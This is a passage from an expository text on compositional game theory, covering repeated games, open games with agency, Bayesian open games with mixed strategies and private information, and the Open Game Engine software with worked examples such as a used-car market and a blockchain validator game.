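The prisoner's dilemma shows what repetition adds. Suppose each player multiplies payoffs by 0.8 for every round of delay. Both follow the strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and otherwise defect for ever. Permanent cooperation is then worth 2/(1−0.8) = 10 to each player, and permanent defection is worth 1/(1−0.8) = 5. If both cooperate now, the later rounds add 0.8×10 = 8 to each player's payoff. If anyone defects, they add only 0.8×5 = 4. In the first round, the players therefore face these total payoffs:

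| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: C** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **First player: D** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Now (C,C) is an equilibrium, because a player who defects gets 7 instead of 10. The round is the same open game as before, with the same strategies and selection functions. Only its context has changed, because its payoff function now includes the effect of each result on later play.

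The threat behind this cooperation is credible. Once somebody has defected, both players plan to defect for ever, so every outcome of the current round adds the same 4 to each player's payoff. Adding a constant does not change the best responses, so (D,D) is the only equilibrium of the round, as in the original game, and neither player would want to abandon the punishment. With a general discount factor β, cooperation under grim trigger is an equilibrium if 2/(1−β) ≥ 3 + β/(1−β), that is, if β ≥ 0.5.

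This cooperation breaks down if the players know which round is last, even if it is a thousand rounds away. Nothing follows the last round, so both players defect in it whatever happened before. Play in the second-to-last round therefore cannot affect later play, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### When one-step deviations are enough

The calculation for grim trigger tested only deviations in which a player changes a single move and then returns to their plan. A player could also defect in several rounds or follow a different strategy altogether. By the one-shot deviation principle, it is often unnecessary to check these more complicated deviations.

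The reason is clearest in a game with finitely many rounds where everyone sees all earlier moves. Suppose no player can gain by changing a single move after any history, and consider a player who deviates several times. The player could undo the last deviation without losing anything, since it is a single change. The same argument then applies to the deviation before it, and so on until none are left. The original plan is therefore at least as good as the deviating one, so a profile with no profitable one-step deviations is subgame perfect.

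With infinitely many rounds, there may be no last deviation. Discounting solves this if the payoffs in each round are bounded. Suppose an infinite deviation gained 1. After some round, all later moves together could change the total by less than 0.5, so the player could stop deviating there and still gain, which the finite argument has already ruled out. One-step tests are therefore enough for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with β below 1. This argument requires the distant future to have little effect on the total, a condition much like the continuity that Escardó and Oliva's product needs in infinite games.

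For other payoff functions, the principle can fail. Suppose one player chooses Save or Spend in each of infinitely many rounds, and gets 1 for saving in every round and 0 otherwise. The plan to spend in every round passes every one-step test, because saving once and then returning to the plan still gives 0. But saving in every round gives 1, so the plan is not optimal.

This affects the equilibria of G_ω, because their definition amounts to a one-step test after every finite history. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* allows any payoff function on infinite sequences and presents this flexibility as an advantage. With the saver's payoff function, however, the definition counts permanent spending as an equilibrium, even though the saver is the only player and could do better. A modeller who wants subgame perfect equilibria from this construction therefore has to check separately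 that testing one-step deviations is enough for the chosen payoffs.

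## One player, many decisions

The saver could gain only by changing many decisions at once, and testing one decision at a time does not detect that gain. The same problem can arise when a player makes only two decisions. An open game in its original form contains decisions but no players, and its composition rules test each decision with all the others held fixed. If one person makes two of the decisions, the rules treat that person as two people who cannot coordinate a change of plan.

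### Two trees with different players

Capucci and colleagues illustrate the defect with a pair of game trees. In one tree, three players each make a single decision, Left or Right. Player 1 moves first. Player 2 moves next if player 1 chose Left, and player 3 moves next if player 1 chose Right. The payoffs are listed in the order of the players:

| Player 1's move | Next move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
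| Left | player 2: Left | 1, 3, 1 |
| Left | player 2: Right | 4, 0, 4 |
| Right | player 3: Left | 0, 0, 0 |
| Right | player 3: Right | 8, 5, 8 |

Suppose all three plan to choose Left, which leads to the payoffs (1,3,1). If player 1 switched to Right, player 1 would get 0 instead of 1, given player 3's plan. If player 2 switched, player 2 would get 0 instead of 3. Player 3 never acts, so switching would change nothing. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although all three players would prefer (8,5,8).

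In the other tree, player 1 also makes player 3's decision, and everything else stays the same. Player 1 can now change both moves to Right and get 8 instead of 1, so the profile in which every move is Left is no longer an equilibrium. The three-player tree also has two equilibria in which players 1 and 3 choose Right, one for each plan of player 2, and these remain equilibria after the change. Players 1 and 3 already had identical payoffs in every outcome of the three-player tree, but they could still get stuck at all Left because neither could reach 8 by changing only their own move.

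Subgame perfection would exclude the all-Left profile in both trees, since choosing Left after Right gives up a payoff of 8. By the one-shot deviation principle, splitting one player in such finite trees into several players with the same payoffs, each making one decision, does not change which profiles are subgame perfect.

The stricter test does not help when one player makes two decisions at the same time. Suppose a company has two factories, each of which can use an old part or a new one. The company earns 1 if both use the old part, 3 if both use the new part and 0 if they differ. If the choices are treated as two separate decisions, using the old part in both factories is an equilibrium, because changing only one factory reduces the profit to 0. A manager in charge of both factories would change both, raising the profit to 3. The stricter test does not rule out the equilibrium, because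 the game has no smaller subgames.

Here the modeller could replace the two decisions with a single decision among four options. This is harder when other players move between the decisions, because a single box has only one place in the diagram.

### Separating the rules from the goals

The repair by Capucci and colleagues begins with a different kind of lens. In the original definition, each strategy profile has its own lens, and the players' rewards matter only inside the best response relation. A parametrised lens includes both the strategies and the rewards. If Σ is the set of strategy profiles and U is the set of possible rewards, a parametrised lens from (X,S) to (Y,R) is an ordinary lens from (Σ×X, U×S) to (Y,R). It consists of two functions:

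play: Σ × X → Y

coplay: Σ × X × R → U × S

In a diagram, strategies enter and rewards leave through the new wires at the top of the box. Observations, moves, payoffs and coutility still use the wires at the sides.

Rewards go to the players inside the box, while coutility goes back to earlier stages. For example, when the publisher pays the writer 30 per cent of a revenue of r, the publisher's coplay function produces a reward of 0.7r and a coutility of 0.3r.

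Capucci and colleagues call a parametrised lens used in this way an arena. It describes the rules of a game and who observes what, but not what the players want. Modellers can join arenas in sequence or in parallel. If two arenas have strategies Σ₁ and Σ₂ and rewards U₁ and U₂, the combined arena has strategies Σ₁×Σ₂ and rewards U₁×U₂.

An open game with agency is an arena together with a selection function ε: (Σ → U) → P(Σ). To find its equilibria in a context (x,k), we first calculate the reward that each strategy profile would bring:

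K(σ) = the U part of coplay(σ, x, k(play(σ,x)))

The equilibria are the profiles in ε(K). The arena and the selection function determine them, so the modeller no longer has to supply a best response relation. In the three-player tree, K sends each of the eight profiles to a list of three payoffs. Each player applies argmax to their own payoff, and the Nash product combines the three goals.

### Giving several decisions to one player

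A modeller changes who controls an arena, without changing the arena, by attaching another lens to the wires at the top. This operation is called reparametrisation. The lens's forward function converts new strategies into strategies for the arena, and its backward function converts the arena's rewards into new rewards.

Regrouping is a reparametrisation that only rearranges the wires. The modeller assigns each old player to a new one, and the new player takes over all the strategies and rewards of the old players assigned to them. To turn the three-player tree into the two-player tree, the modeller assigns players 1 and 3 to a single new player. There are still eight profiles, but two of the moves now belong to the same strategy. If player 2 plans Left, the new player compares four strategies:

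| Move at the start | Planned move after Right | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 |
| Left | Right | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 |
| Right | Right | 8 |

Here argmax selects Right for both moves. In the factory example, regrouping gives the manager a choice among four pairs of parts, and argmax selects the new part for both.

Regrouping alone leaves the new player with two rewards, one from each decision, but argmax needs a single number. In the tree, the two rewards are always equal, so the modeller can keep either. If the rewards are earnings from different rounds, the modeller can add them with a further reparametrisation. The same method can describe a coalition whose members share their profits.

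Modellers also need regrouping when they join two games with the same players. Joining two two-player games gives an arena with four players, because nothing in it identifies player 1 of one game with player 1 of the other. Regrouping reduces the number to two. It can also add dummy players, who have only one strategy and no effect on the game.

### Positions a player cannot tell apart

An information set is a set of positions in a game tree that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. The player has to choose the same move at all of them. Capucci and colleagues give an example in which player 1 chooses Left or Right and player 2 then chooses a or b:

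| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Left** | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Right** | 5, 2 | 0, 2 |

If player 2 sees the first move, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses Left and player 2 plans to play a after Left and b after Right. Player 1 gets 1 and would get 0 by switching to Right, while player 2 gets 4, the highest available payoff. If player 2 does not see the first move, player 2 cannot follow this plan and can only choose "always a" or "always b".

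The modeller imposes this restriction with a lens that clones moves. The arena has a separate decision for each position, so it needs a pair of moves from player 2. With the lens added, player 2 chooses a single move m, which the forward function copies to both positions as the pair (m,m). The backward function passes on the reward.

Capucci and colleagues say the only equilibrium of the restricted game is (Right,a), with payoffs (5,2). By their own definition, (Right,b) is an equilibrium too. Player 1 gets 0 from either move against b, and player 2 gets 2 from either move against Right, so neither gains by switching.

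Besides modelling information sets, cloning can make a player use the same strategy in every round of a repeated game, or link the decisions of several firms that rely on one AI model. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The diagram contains two copies of the discriminator, one judging real images and the other generated ones, and both must have the same weights. A lens copies the weights in the forward pass and adds the two gradients, which indicate how to adjust the weights, in the backward pass.

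Capucci and colleagues summarised the difficulty as "agency is non-local" in the slides for a 2021 talk. One player's decisions may be far apart in a diagram, with other players' moves between them. Joining boxes through the wires at their sides cannot link these decisions, so the link has to run across the top.

### Why the goals come last

Capucci and colleagues recommend building a game in two steps:

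1. Join smaller arenas into the full arena, then use regrouping and other reparametrisations to give each player the right decisions.
2. Give each player a selection function and combine these functions with the Nash product.

Attaching the goals earlier can discard information that a player needs. In the three-player tree, suppose all the planned moves are Left. With the other moves fixed, Left at the start gives 1 and Right gives 0. Either of Player 3's moves gives 1, because play never reaches that decision. The payoff of 8 appears in neither comparison, since it requires changing both the first move and Player 3's move. The arena still contains it, because K gives the rewards for every profile.

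Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, concludes that there is a standard way to break up a coalition but no standard way to form one. To break up a coalition, the modeller takes its joint payoff function and gives each member the part in which only that member's strategy varies. To form one, the members also have to agree on how to divide the payoffs, which the rules of the game do not specify.

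### Translating game trees

Capucci and colleagues use arenas to translate whole game trees into open games, working from the tips of each tree towards its start. Each tip becomes an arena without decisions. Each position where a player moves becomes a decision, followed by an operator that continues with the arena for the branch the player chose. The decision sends one copy of the payoffs to its player as a reward and another back to earlier decisions. At each step, the translation regroups each player's decisions into a single strategy.

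The paper proves that if every player in a tree sees all earlier moves, the resulting open game has the same Nash equilibria as the tree, provided that the context is the tree's own payoff function and every player's goal is argmax. A second theorem extends this to trees with information sets. The translation first ignores the information sets, then clones moves so that each player makes the same choice throughout each set, and adds the goals last.

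The equilibria agree because the completed arena sends each strategy profile to the payoffs at the tip it reaches. The Nash product then tests whether any player could do better with a different strategy. After regrouping, a strategy covers all of a player's decisions, so the test includes changes to several moves at once, as the definition of Nash equilibrium for game trees requires.

A player may now move more than once, and earlier moves may change the available options, unlike in the sequential games that Ghani and colleagues covered. The new translation also shortens the argument. In an earlier thesis, Hedges needed eight pages to prove a result for trees without hidden moves.

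The theorems apply only to finite trees and Nash equilibrium. All-Left still counts as an equilibrium of the three-player tree because it meets the Nash definition. Capucci and colleagues list subgame perfection as future work. They also point out that game trees make little use of coplay, because their payoffs mostly travel back unchanged. The translation is a check that the new theory covers the old one. A modeller starting from scratch may find a simpler arena, as with the simultaneous carmakers in the tyre market.

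### Who chooses what happens next

The operator & continues with one of several branches. It is the external choice of *Morphisms of open games*, adapted to arenas. The environment decides which arena the players enter, and they receive rewards only from that arena. For the later players in a tree, this environment includes the earlier players.

The paper also introduces internal choice, written ⊕, in which the players decide which arena to enter. A strategy profile then consists of a choice of arena and a profile for that arena only. If one arena has three profiles and another has five, their internal choice has 3+5 = 8 profiles, while their external choice has 3×5 = 15 because the players must prepare for both arenas.

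With several players, internal choice doesn't specify who makes the decision, so the modeller has to do so with a reparametrisation. Capucci and colleagues use a vote as an example. Each player's strategy contains a vote and a plan for every arena. The players enter the arena that wins a majority. If none does, they enter a default arena, which might give everyone a penalty. To let one player decide alone, the modeller would attach a different lens to the same arena.

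Both operators require the alternatives to have the same set of payoffs R. This is inconvenient if, for example, one branch ends in a sum of money and another in a verdict of guilty or not guilty. Dependent lenses remove the restriction by letting the set of possible backward values vary with the forward value. CyberCat Institute's *Colimits of Selection Functions* (2024) proves that selection functions connected by dependent lenses form a category with all colimits, a family of constructions that includes ways of combining alternatives. The proof shows that these constructions exist but not how to calculate them, which the article leaves to a planned paper on branching open games. Its author also admits to having no serious examples yet of selection functions that need dependent lenses.

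### Goals still do not compose

Joining two games in sequence or in parallel combines their selection functions through the Nash product, which treats the players of the two games as separate. When one player makes the decisions in both games, the original selection functions do not determine what that player wants.

Suppose one agent takes over both decisions in the prisoner's dilemma and receives both payoffs. Several goals are possible:

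| Goal of the single agent | Profiles selected |
|---|---|
| make the sum of the payoffs as large as possible | (C,C) |
| make the higher of the two payoffs as large as possible | (C,D), (D,C) |
| reject a profile only if another makes both payoffs higher | (C,C), (C,D), (D,C) |
| keep the two original goals and never change both moves at once | (D,D) |

The rules, the payoffs and the two original argmax functions are the same in every row. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues choose the sum, and show two equivalent ways to model it. The modeller can add the payoffs before they reach an ordinary argmax, or leave the arena unchanged and use a selection function that takes pairs of payoffs and maximises their sum. Either way, the modeller has to decide that the agent wants the sum.

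External choice raises a similar problem. Suppose a delivery company maximises profit in one arena and minimises delay in another. If the company also controls the earlier move that determines which arena comes next, some of its strategies lead to a profit and others to a delay. Neither goal ranks a profit of 100 euros against a delay of two days, so the modeller needs a new selection function that does. Capucci and colleagues state in their slides that neither choice operator extends to selection functions in a standard way, although internal choice can with more refined types.

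A modeller can therefore store an arena and reuse it in many games but, after joining the parts, has to state who the agents are and what they want. This takes little work for most economic models, since every player maximises a payoff. But Capucci and colleagues consider it an open question what kind of mathematical operation assigns argmax to every player of an arena. An answer might allow goals to compose automatically when every player maximises.

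### How the new version relates to the original

*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* claims that open games with agency improve on the original open games. The original theory treats a decision and the agent making it as the same thing. The new theory separates them, as classical game theory does, so one agent can make several decisions.

Every open game with agency can be converted into an open game of the original kind, but with an equilibrium set for each context instead of a full best response relation. The conversion keeps the strategy profiles, the play function and the part of the coplay function that produces coutility. For each context, it calculates K and records the profiles that the selection function accepts. Composing two games, sequentially or in parallel, and then converting the result gives the same game as converting them first and then composing them.

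There is no conversion in the other direction. One reason is that the original definition places no conditions on best responses, so whether a profile is an equilibrium can depend on the payoff of a move that no strategy makes. This cannot happen in a game with agency, because K uses only the payoffs of moves that some strategy makes. The conversion also discards the rewards and the record of which decisions belong to which player, and the equilibria alone are not enough to reconstruct them.

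The claimed improvement is convincing for players who make several decisions, because the original rules give the wrong equilibria for the two-player tree. Capucci later criticised the new version too, objecting that open games with agency "have no agents". The players are only selection functions, which the modeller applies from outside once the arena is complete. The corresponding model of a neural network, by contrast, includes the learning process as part of the system.

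Capucci's alternative passes entire payoff functions backwards through the game instead of single payoffs. Each player becomes a lens that receives a payoff function and returns a set of good strategies. For games in normal form, the completed system sends each strategy profile to its best responses, and its fixed points are the Nash equilibria. This makes the players part of the model but limits composition somewhat. If one player moves both before and after another, Capucci has to convert the play function of the whole game into an arena in a single step, because converting it one move at a time would split that player into two again.

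## Chance, mixed strategies and private information

Every player so far has followed a fixed plan, which is why simultaneous matching pennies had no equilibrium. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets -1. The first player, who wants the coins to match, chooses A with probability p, and the second chooses A with probability q. The first player's expected payoff is then

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

and the second player's is the same with the opposite sign. If q is above 1/2, the first player should always choose A, but then the second should always choose B. Similar reasoning excludes every other pair of probabilities except p = q = 1/2. At that point each player expects 0 whatever they do, so neither gains by switching. Economists call a random choice among plans a mixed strategy.

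Models also need chance events, such as changes in demand, and players who know things that others do not. *Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) added chance, mixed strategies and private information to open games at once. In the preface to a thesis on the subject, Bolt recalls expecting a slight change to the definition, but the first version that worked took about six months.

### Why lenses fail when functions are random

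Letting the two functions in a lens return random results causes a problem when lenses are joined. The formula for joining them recalculates get₁(x), the first lens's forward result, on the way back. An ordinary function gives the same result both times, but if get₁ tosses a coin, the second toss can give a different result from the first.

Consider three stages joined in a row:

1. The first stage tosses a fair coin and sends the result forwards.
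2. The second stage passes the result on. It later pays 1 if the value that comes back matches the result it received, and 0 otherwise.
3. The third stage is a counit, which sends the result back.

There is only one coin, so the payment should always be 1. If the modeller joins the second and third stages first, the formula uses a single toss and copies its result, so the payment is 1. If the modeller joins the first and second stages first, the formula uses one toss for the value that comes back and another for the result it is compared with, so the payment is 1 only half the time. Because the payment depends on the order of joining, lenses with random functions do not form a category.

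Bolt and colleagues trace the problem to copying. Tossing a coin once and copying the result gives two heads or two tails, but tossing it twice can also give one of each. Only functions without randomness give the same result both ways.

### Optics: storing what happened

The solution uses optics, a generalisation of lenses that Mitchell Riley had studied. An optic from (X,S) to (Y,R) has a set M of possible memories and two random functions:

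forward: X → D(M × Y)

backward: M × R → D(S)

Here D(Z) is the set of probability distributions on Z that give positive probability to only finitely many elements. The forward function produces a move and a memory. The backward function uses this memory instead of recalculating what happened. The composite of two optics stores both memories and runs each forward function only once.

In the coin example, the second and third stages each store the result they receive. Both stored results come from the same toss, so the payment is always 1, whichever stages the modeller joins first.

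Two optics can describe the same process with different memories. One might store "heads" and convert it to the number 1 on the way back, while another converts it first and stores the number. By definition, two optics are equal if they differ only in whether such a calculation happens before or after storage. Without randomness, optics are equivalent to ordinary lenses, because the memory can be the observation x.

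### Contexts with hidden states

The context of an open game, originally an observation x and a payoff function k, needs a similar fix. Bolt and colleagues found that replacing x with a distribution on X and letting k be random fails when three games are composed in parallel.

Suppose players H and K both see the result of one coin toss and announce it. Player G sees nothing and must bet or pass. Passing gives G a payoff of 0.5. Betting gives G a payoff of 1 if the two announcements agree and -1 if they differ. The announcements always agree, so G should bet. If the modeller groups H with K, G's context gives this answer. If the modeller groups G with H, the calculation averages over K's announcement separately from H's, as if they had seen different coins. The announcements would then agree only half the time, so betting would be worth 0 and G would pass.

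A context for a Bayesian open game therefore has three parts:

- a set Θ of states that the game's players cannot observe
- a joint distribution p on Θ × X
- a payoff function k: Θ × Y → D(R)

In the example, Θ records the result of the toss, so both announcements depend on the same coin under either grouping. Bolt and colleagues prove that open games defined with optics and these contexts again form a symmetric monoidal category.

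### Bayesian agents

The joint distribution p is the agent's prior, its belief before observing anything. After observing x, the agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior, the updated probability of each hidden state θ:

p(θ | x) = p(θ,x) / (sum of p(θ′,x) over all θ′)

A Bayesian agent is a decision of type (X,1) → (Y,ℝ). A strategy σ assigns to each observation x in X a distribution σ(x) over moves in Y. It is a best response if, for every x with positive probability, σ(x) maximises the expected value of k under the posterior given x.

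Bolt and colleagues illustrate this with two coins that share the same bias. Both coins favour the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails, and each lands on that side 75 per cent of the time. The agent sees one coin land and guesses the result of the other, earning 1 for a correct guess. The coins agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 5/8. After seeing heads, the agent's posterior probability that the hidden coin landed heads is therefore 5/8, and its only best response is to guess whatever it saw. If the context left out the correlation between the coins, the posterior would stay at 1/2 and every strategy would be a best response.

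### Selling a used car

The same tools can model private information, using an idea from the economist John Harsanyi. A player's type is what that player knows privately, such as how much a bidder values a painting. Types are drawn at random from a prior that everyone knows, and each player sees only their own type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises their expected payoff for every type they could have, given the other players' strategies.

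One of the examples that Bolt and colleagues draw as an open game is George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which only the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon", meaning a bad one. Suppose the values are as follows:

| Quality | Prior probability | Worth to seller | Worth to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Lemon | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The seller sees the car's quality and sets a price of 9 or 3. The buyer sees only the price and then buys or refuses. If the car is sold, the seller gains the price minus the car's value to the seller, and the buyer gains the car's value to the buyer minus the price. If not, both get 0.

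Suppose the seller always asks 9 for a good car. For a lemon, the seller asks 9 with probability 1/5 and 3 with probability 4/5. Combining this strategy with the prior gives the joint distribution in the buyer's context, where quality is the hidden state and price is the observation:

| | Price 9 | Price 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lemon | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At a price of 9, the posterior probability of a good car is 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. The car is then worth 9 to the buyer on average, so buying and refusing are equally good. At a price of 3, the car is certainly a lemon, but the buyer still gains 1 by buying it.

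Suppose the buyer accepts a price of 9 with probability 1/7 and always accepts a price of 3. The seller of a lemon expects a gain of 7 × 1/7 = 1 from asking 9 and gains 1 from asking 3, so mixing the two prices is a best response. The seller of a good car expects a gain of 1/7 from asking 9 and would lose 5 by selling at 3. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Good cars sell only 1/7 of the time, even though both sides would gain from each sale at 9. Lemons sell about 83 per cent of the time.

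The modeller supplies only the prior, the payoffs and the flow of information. The composition rule then determines the buyer's joint distribution from the seller's strategy.

### Signals that players share

Bayesian open games also allow several players to see the same random event. In Bolt's example, two friends, here called Anna and Ben, have forgotten which of two restaurants they agreed to meet at. If both go to the Italian restaurant, Anna gets 3 and Ben gets 2. If both go to the Thai restaurant, Anna gets 2 and Ben gets 3. If they miss each other, both get 0.

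Meeting at either restaurant is a pure equilibrium that favours one player. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player goes to their favourite with probability 3/5. They then meet only 48 per cent of the time, and each expects a payoff of 1.2. If both can see a fair coin, they can agree to go to the Italian restaurant after heads and the Thai one after tails. They then always meet, each expects 2.5, and neither gains by departing from the plan. This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced.

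The equilibria of this open game are the correlated equilibria of the original game that a fair coin makes possible, including those in which both friends ignore the coin. Bolt identifies them with the correlated equilibria without this restriction, but other correlated equilibria need a different signal.

### The distributive-law construction

*Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps the play and coplay functions deterministic and changes only the equilibria, which for each context are now distributions over strategy profiles rather than single profiles. Payoffs must be values that one can average, such as numbers. Matching pennies can then be built from two decisions placed side by side, each maximising expected payoff, and in its only equilibrium each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

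A modeller can convert a pure open game into a probabilistic one by treating each equilibrium as a distribution that puts probability 1 on a single strategy profile. This conversion adds no mixed equilibria. To get them, the modeller has to start from decisions that already allow mixing.

Joining games in sequence is harder. If the first player mixes, the second game starts from a random state, but its equilibria are known only for each definite state. Ghani and colleagues handle this with a distributive law, a rule that turns a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. If the equilibrium set is {a} with probability 1/2 and {b,c} with probability 1/2, the law returns every distribution that gives 1/2 to a and divides the other 1/2 between b and c. It satisfies only a weak version of the usual conditions for such laws, because Maaike Zwart and Dan Marsden had proved that no law satisfies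 all of them here.

The construction works in the paper's entry game, where two firms decide in turn whether to enter a market. A lone entrant earns 5, and both lose 10 if both enter. Ghani and colleagues use the conditioning operator, so the second firm's plan must be optimal whichever move the first firm makes. In the only equilibrium, the first firm enters and the second plans to do the opposite of whatever the first does.

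They also say they do not yet know what the law does in general without conditioning. The restaurant game shows that it can give wrong answers. If Ben's decision is drawn to the left of Anna's, with no wire between them, applying the law means taking Anna's best reply to each of Ben's choices, which is always the restaurant he chose, and mixing these replies in the proportions in which Ben chooses. Anna's probabilities must therefore equal Ben's, although she cannot see where he goes.

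Ben is willing to mix only if Anna chooses Italian with probability 3/5, so the rule accepts the profile in which both choose Italian with probability 3/5. But when Ben plays this strategy, Italian is worth 9/5 to Anna and Thai only 4/5, so Anna should always choose Italian. The rule also rejects the true mixed equilibrium, in which Ben chooses Italian with probability 2/5.

Placing the two decisions directly side by side gives the correct equilibria, so two readings of the same diagram give different equilibria. The paper states as a theorem that its games form a symmetric monoidal category, but this example violates the interchange law. Bayesian open games avoid the problem because Ben's choice is a hidden state in Anna's context, and Anna maximises her average payoff over it.

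The two constructions also differ in what they cover:

| | Bayesian open games | Distributive law |
|---|---|---|
| Players who randomise | yes, separately after each observation | yes, once among complete plans |
| Chance events | yes | only unobserved ones, by averaging payoffs in advance |
| Private types | yes | no |
| Correlated equilibria | yes, with a shared signal | an open question |

The distributive-law version needs less mathematics and is enough for simultaneous games in which players only randomise independently. Any game with private information requires the additional mathematics of optics.

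### Agreement with the classical theory

Bolt and colleagues prove that any classical Bayesian game, in which chance draws the types and all players then act simultaneously, can be turned into an open game with the same best response relation. The open game therefore has the same Bayesian Nash equilibria.

A second theorem covers game trees with chance and hidden moves, provided that all paths have the same length and positions that a player cannot tell apart belong to the same stage. Only one player may move at each stage, with the same options at every position in that stage. A modeller can make other trees meet these conditions by adding dummy moves, but Bolt and colleagues call this unsatisfactory. They offer the theorem as evidence of what Bayesian open games can express, and do not recommend it as a practical translation.

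The theorem as stated also allows one player to move at several stages, which is a mistake because the construction gives each stage its own agent. Like the original theory, it would treat the manager of the two factories as two people, and so count using the old part in both factories as an equilibrium. The result holds if each player moves at only one stage.

### Beliefs after unexpected moves

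The used-car market has one pure equilibrium, in which the seller asks 9 for every car and the buyer refuses both 9 and 3. The buyer learns nothing from a price of 9, so the car is worth 7 on average and refusing is right. A price of 3 has probability 0, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by 0. The definition of a Bayesian agent sets no condition for such observations, so the buyer may plan to refuse a price of 3. This plan makes no sense, since even a lemon is worth 4 to the buyer, but it leaves the seller of a lemon with nothing to gain by asking 3.

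The fault resembles the empty threat in the entry game, but subgame perfection does not remove it. The buyer does not know the car's quality, so no subgame starts at the buyer's decision. Economists instead make beliefs part of the solution. In a sequential equilibrium, as *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (2024) explains, players' strategies must be optimal given their beliefs everywhere in the game, and the beliefs must be consistent with the strategies. The buyer must therefore hold some belief about the quality of a car priced at 3. Whatever that belief is, the buyer gains at least 1 by buying, so refusing cannot be optimal.

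A slightly weaker concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, also excludes the refusal. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows that every sequential equilibrium is perfect Bayesian and every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is subgame perfect, but that neither converse holds. Bolt and colleagues leave open whether compositional game theory can include either concept.

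Bayesian agents also start with correct beliefs about chance. According to Bolt's thesis, the theory cannot yet describe games in which players have different or mistaken priors, or games that depend on what players believe about each other's beliefs. Part of this restriction may be easy to relax. Bayes' rule appears only in the definition of the agent, not in the rules for joining games, so a modeller could substitute an agent who, for example, reacts too little to new evidence. Bolt and colleagues mention this possibility for behavioural economics but do not explore it.

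### Branching on chance

These constructions use only distributions with finitely many possible outcomes. Bolt and colleagues expect Bayesian open games to extend to continuous quantities, such as a price that can be any real number. Letting the rest of the game depend on a chance event is harder, as when a company faces a lawsuit in one case and a takeover bid in another. This requires external choice, which they say is not well understood for Bayesian games.

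*Fibre optics* (2021) explains that external choice corresponds to a coproduct, a general way to combine alternatives. Ordinary lenses and optics lack coproducts, but *Dependent Optics* (2022) gives conditions under which a broader class of optics has them for finitely many alternatives. Researchers have not agreed on how to define this broader class. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024) counts at least four definitions and criticises one for producing optics and dependent lenses separately, without a single category that contains both.

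Hedges says that games which branch on a discrete random variable with infinitely many values involve "extremely difficult mathematics that we only partially understand". Hedges gives the example of a binomial distribution, but that has only finitely many outcomes when the number of trials is fixed. A clearer example is a game whose next stage depends on how many coin tosses it takes to get heads, since that number has no upper limit.

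## Software, learning agents and approximate equilibria

Calculating contexts by hand soon becomes tedious. The Open Game Engine, open-source software by Hedges, Zahn and others, automates this. CyberCat Institute's *Open Game Engine* describes it as a language for defining and analysing games, built inside the programming language Haskell. A modeller writes each component as a block of code that names its observations, moves, payoffs and coutility. The modeller joins two components by giving the same name to the wire leaving one and the wire entering the other.

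### A program that checks equilibria

In CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025), Hedges explains the definition at the centre of the code. Slightly simplified, an open game in the engine consists of two functions:

play: strategy profile → optic

evaluate: strategy profile → context → report

The optic contains the play and coplay functions of the original definition. Ordinary lenses are enough for pure strategies, but most serious models use the optics and contexts of Bayesian open games. The evaluate function replaces the best response relation. In the engine, it returns a record for each decision, with the player's move and payoff, the best available move and its payoff, and what the player could and could not see. The mathematical version would return only whether the profile is an equilibrium.

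For the profile (C,D) in the prisoner's dilemma, the record would contain the following:

| Player | Move | Payoff | Best move | Payoff from best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | 0 | D | 1 |
| Second | D | 3 | D | 3 |

The first player could gain 1 by switching, so (C,D) is not an equilibrium. The engine tests only the profile the modeller supplies and does not search for an equilibrium. Other software does, such as Gambit, a library of tools that compute equilibria of finite games. A user of the Open Game Engine can check every profile, but only if the game is small.

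### Checking a blockchain and a cake

CyberCat Institute's *A Software Engine For Game Theoretic Modelling* (2022) applies the engine to mechanism design, using a simplified Ethereum blockchain protocol. In each episode, a proposer may add a block to a shared chain of records, and two validators vote on which block is the latest. The next episode determines the rewards, which go to players whose choices lie on the chain with the most support. One episode can therefore be an open game, though it is not a complete one. The modeller supplies a context consisting of an existing chain and a function for the later payments.

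If the existing chain has no forks, honest behaviour passes the check. The developers then start from a chain in which the previous proposer has deliberately delayed a block. The validators see two candidates for the latest block, one honest and one from the attacker, and neither has any votes. It is an equilibrium for both validators to vote for the honest block, but it is also an equilibrium for both to vote for the attacker's block, because validators who disagree lose their reward.

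Researchers had already described this attack, so the engine did not discover it. The model also leaves out whether the attacker gains from the delay, because it treats the delay as part of the starting chain and not as a decision. The developers report a third result, that choosing between the two blocks at random is not an equilibrium because the validators might disagree. This is puzzling, because if each validator is paid only for agreeing with the other, who votes for each block half the time, both votes earn the same on average and neither validator gains by switching. The result must come from some other feature of the model.

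Jansma used the engine to check the cake-cutting games described earlier. On each turn, a player chooses a piece and then cuts it, and a three-player game joins three copies of this component. For the chained version of "I cut, you choose", the check confirmed that the very unequal division is an equilibrium and that offering the next player a fair share is not. It also confirmed the fair equilibrium under the revised rule.

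Such a check covers one profile for one number of players, so Jansma's general results needed ordinary mathematics. One is that the unfair division's Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, is about 1 − 3/n for n players, or about 0.9 for thirty players.

### From checking to dynamic programming

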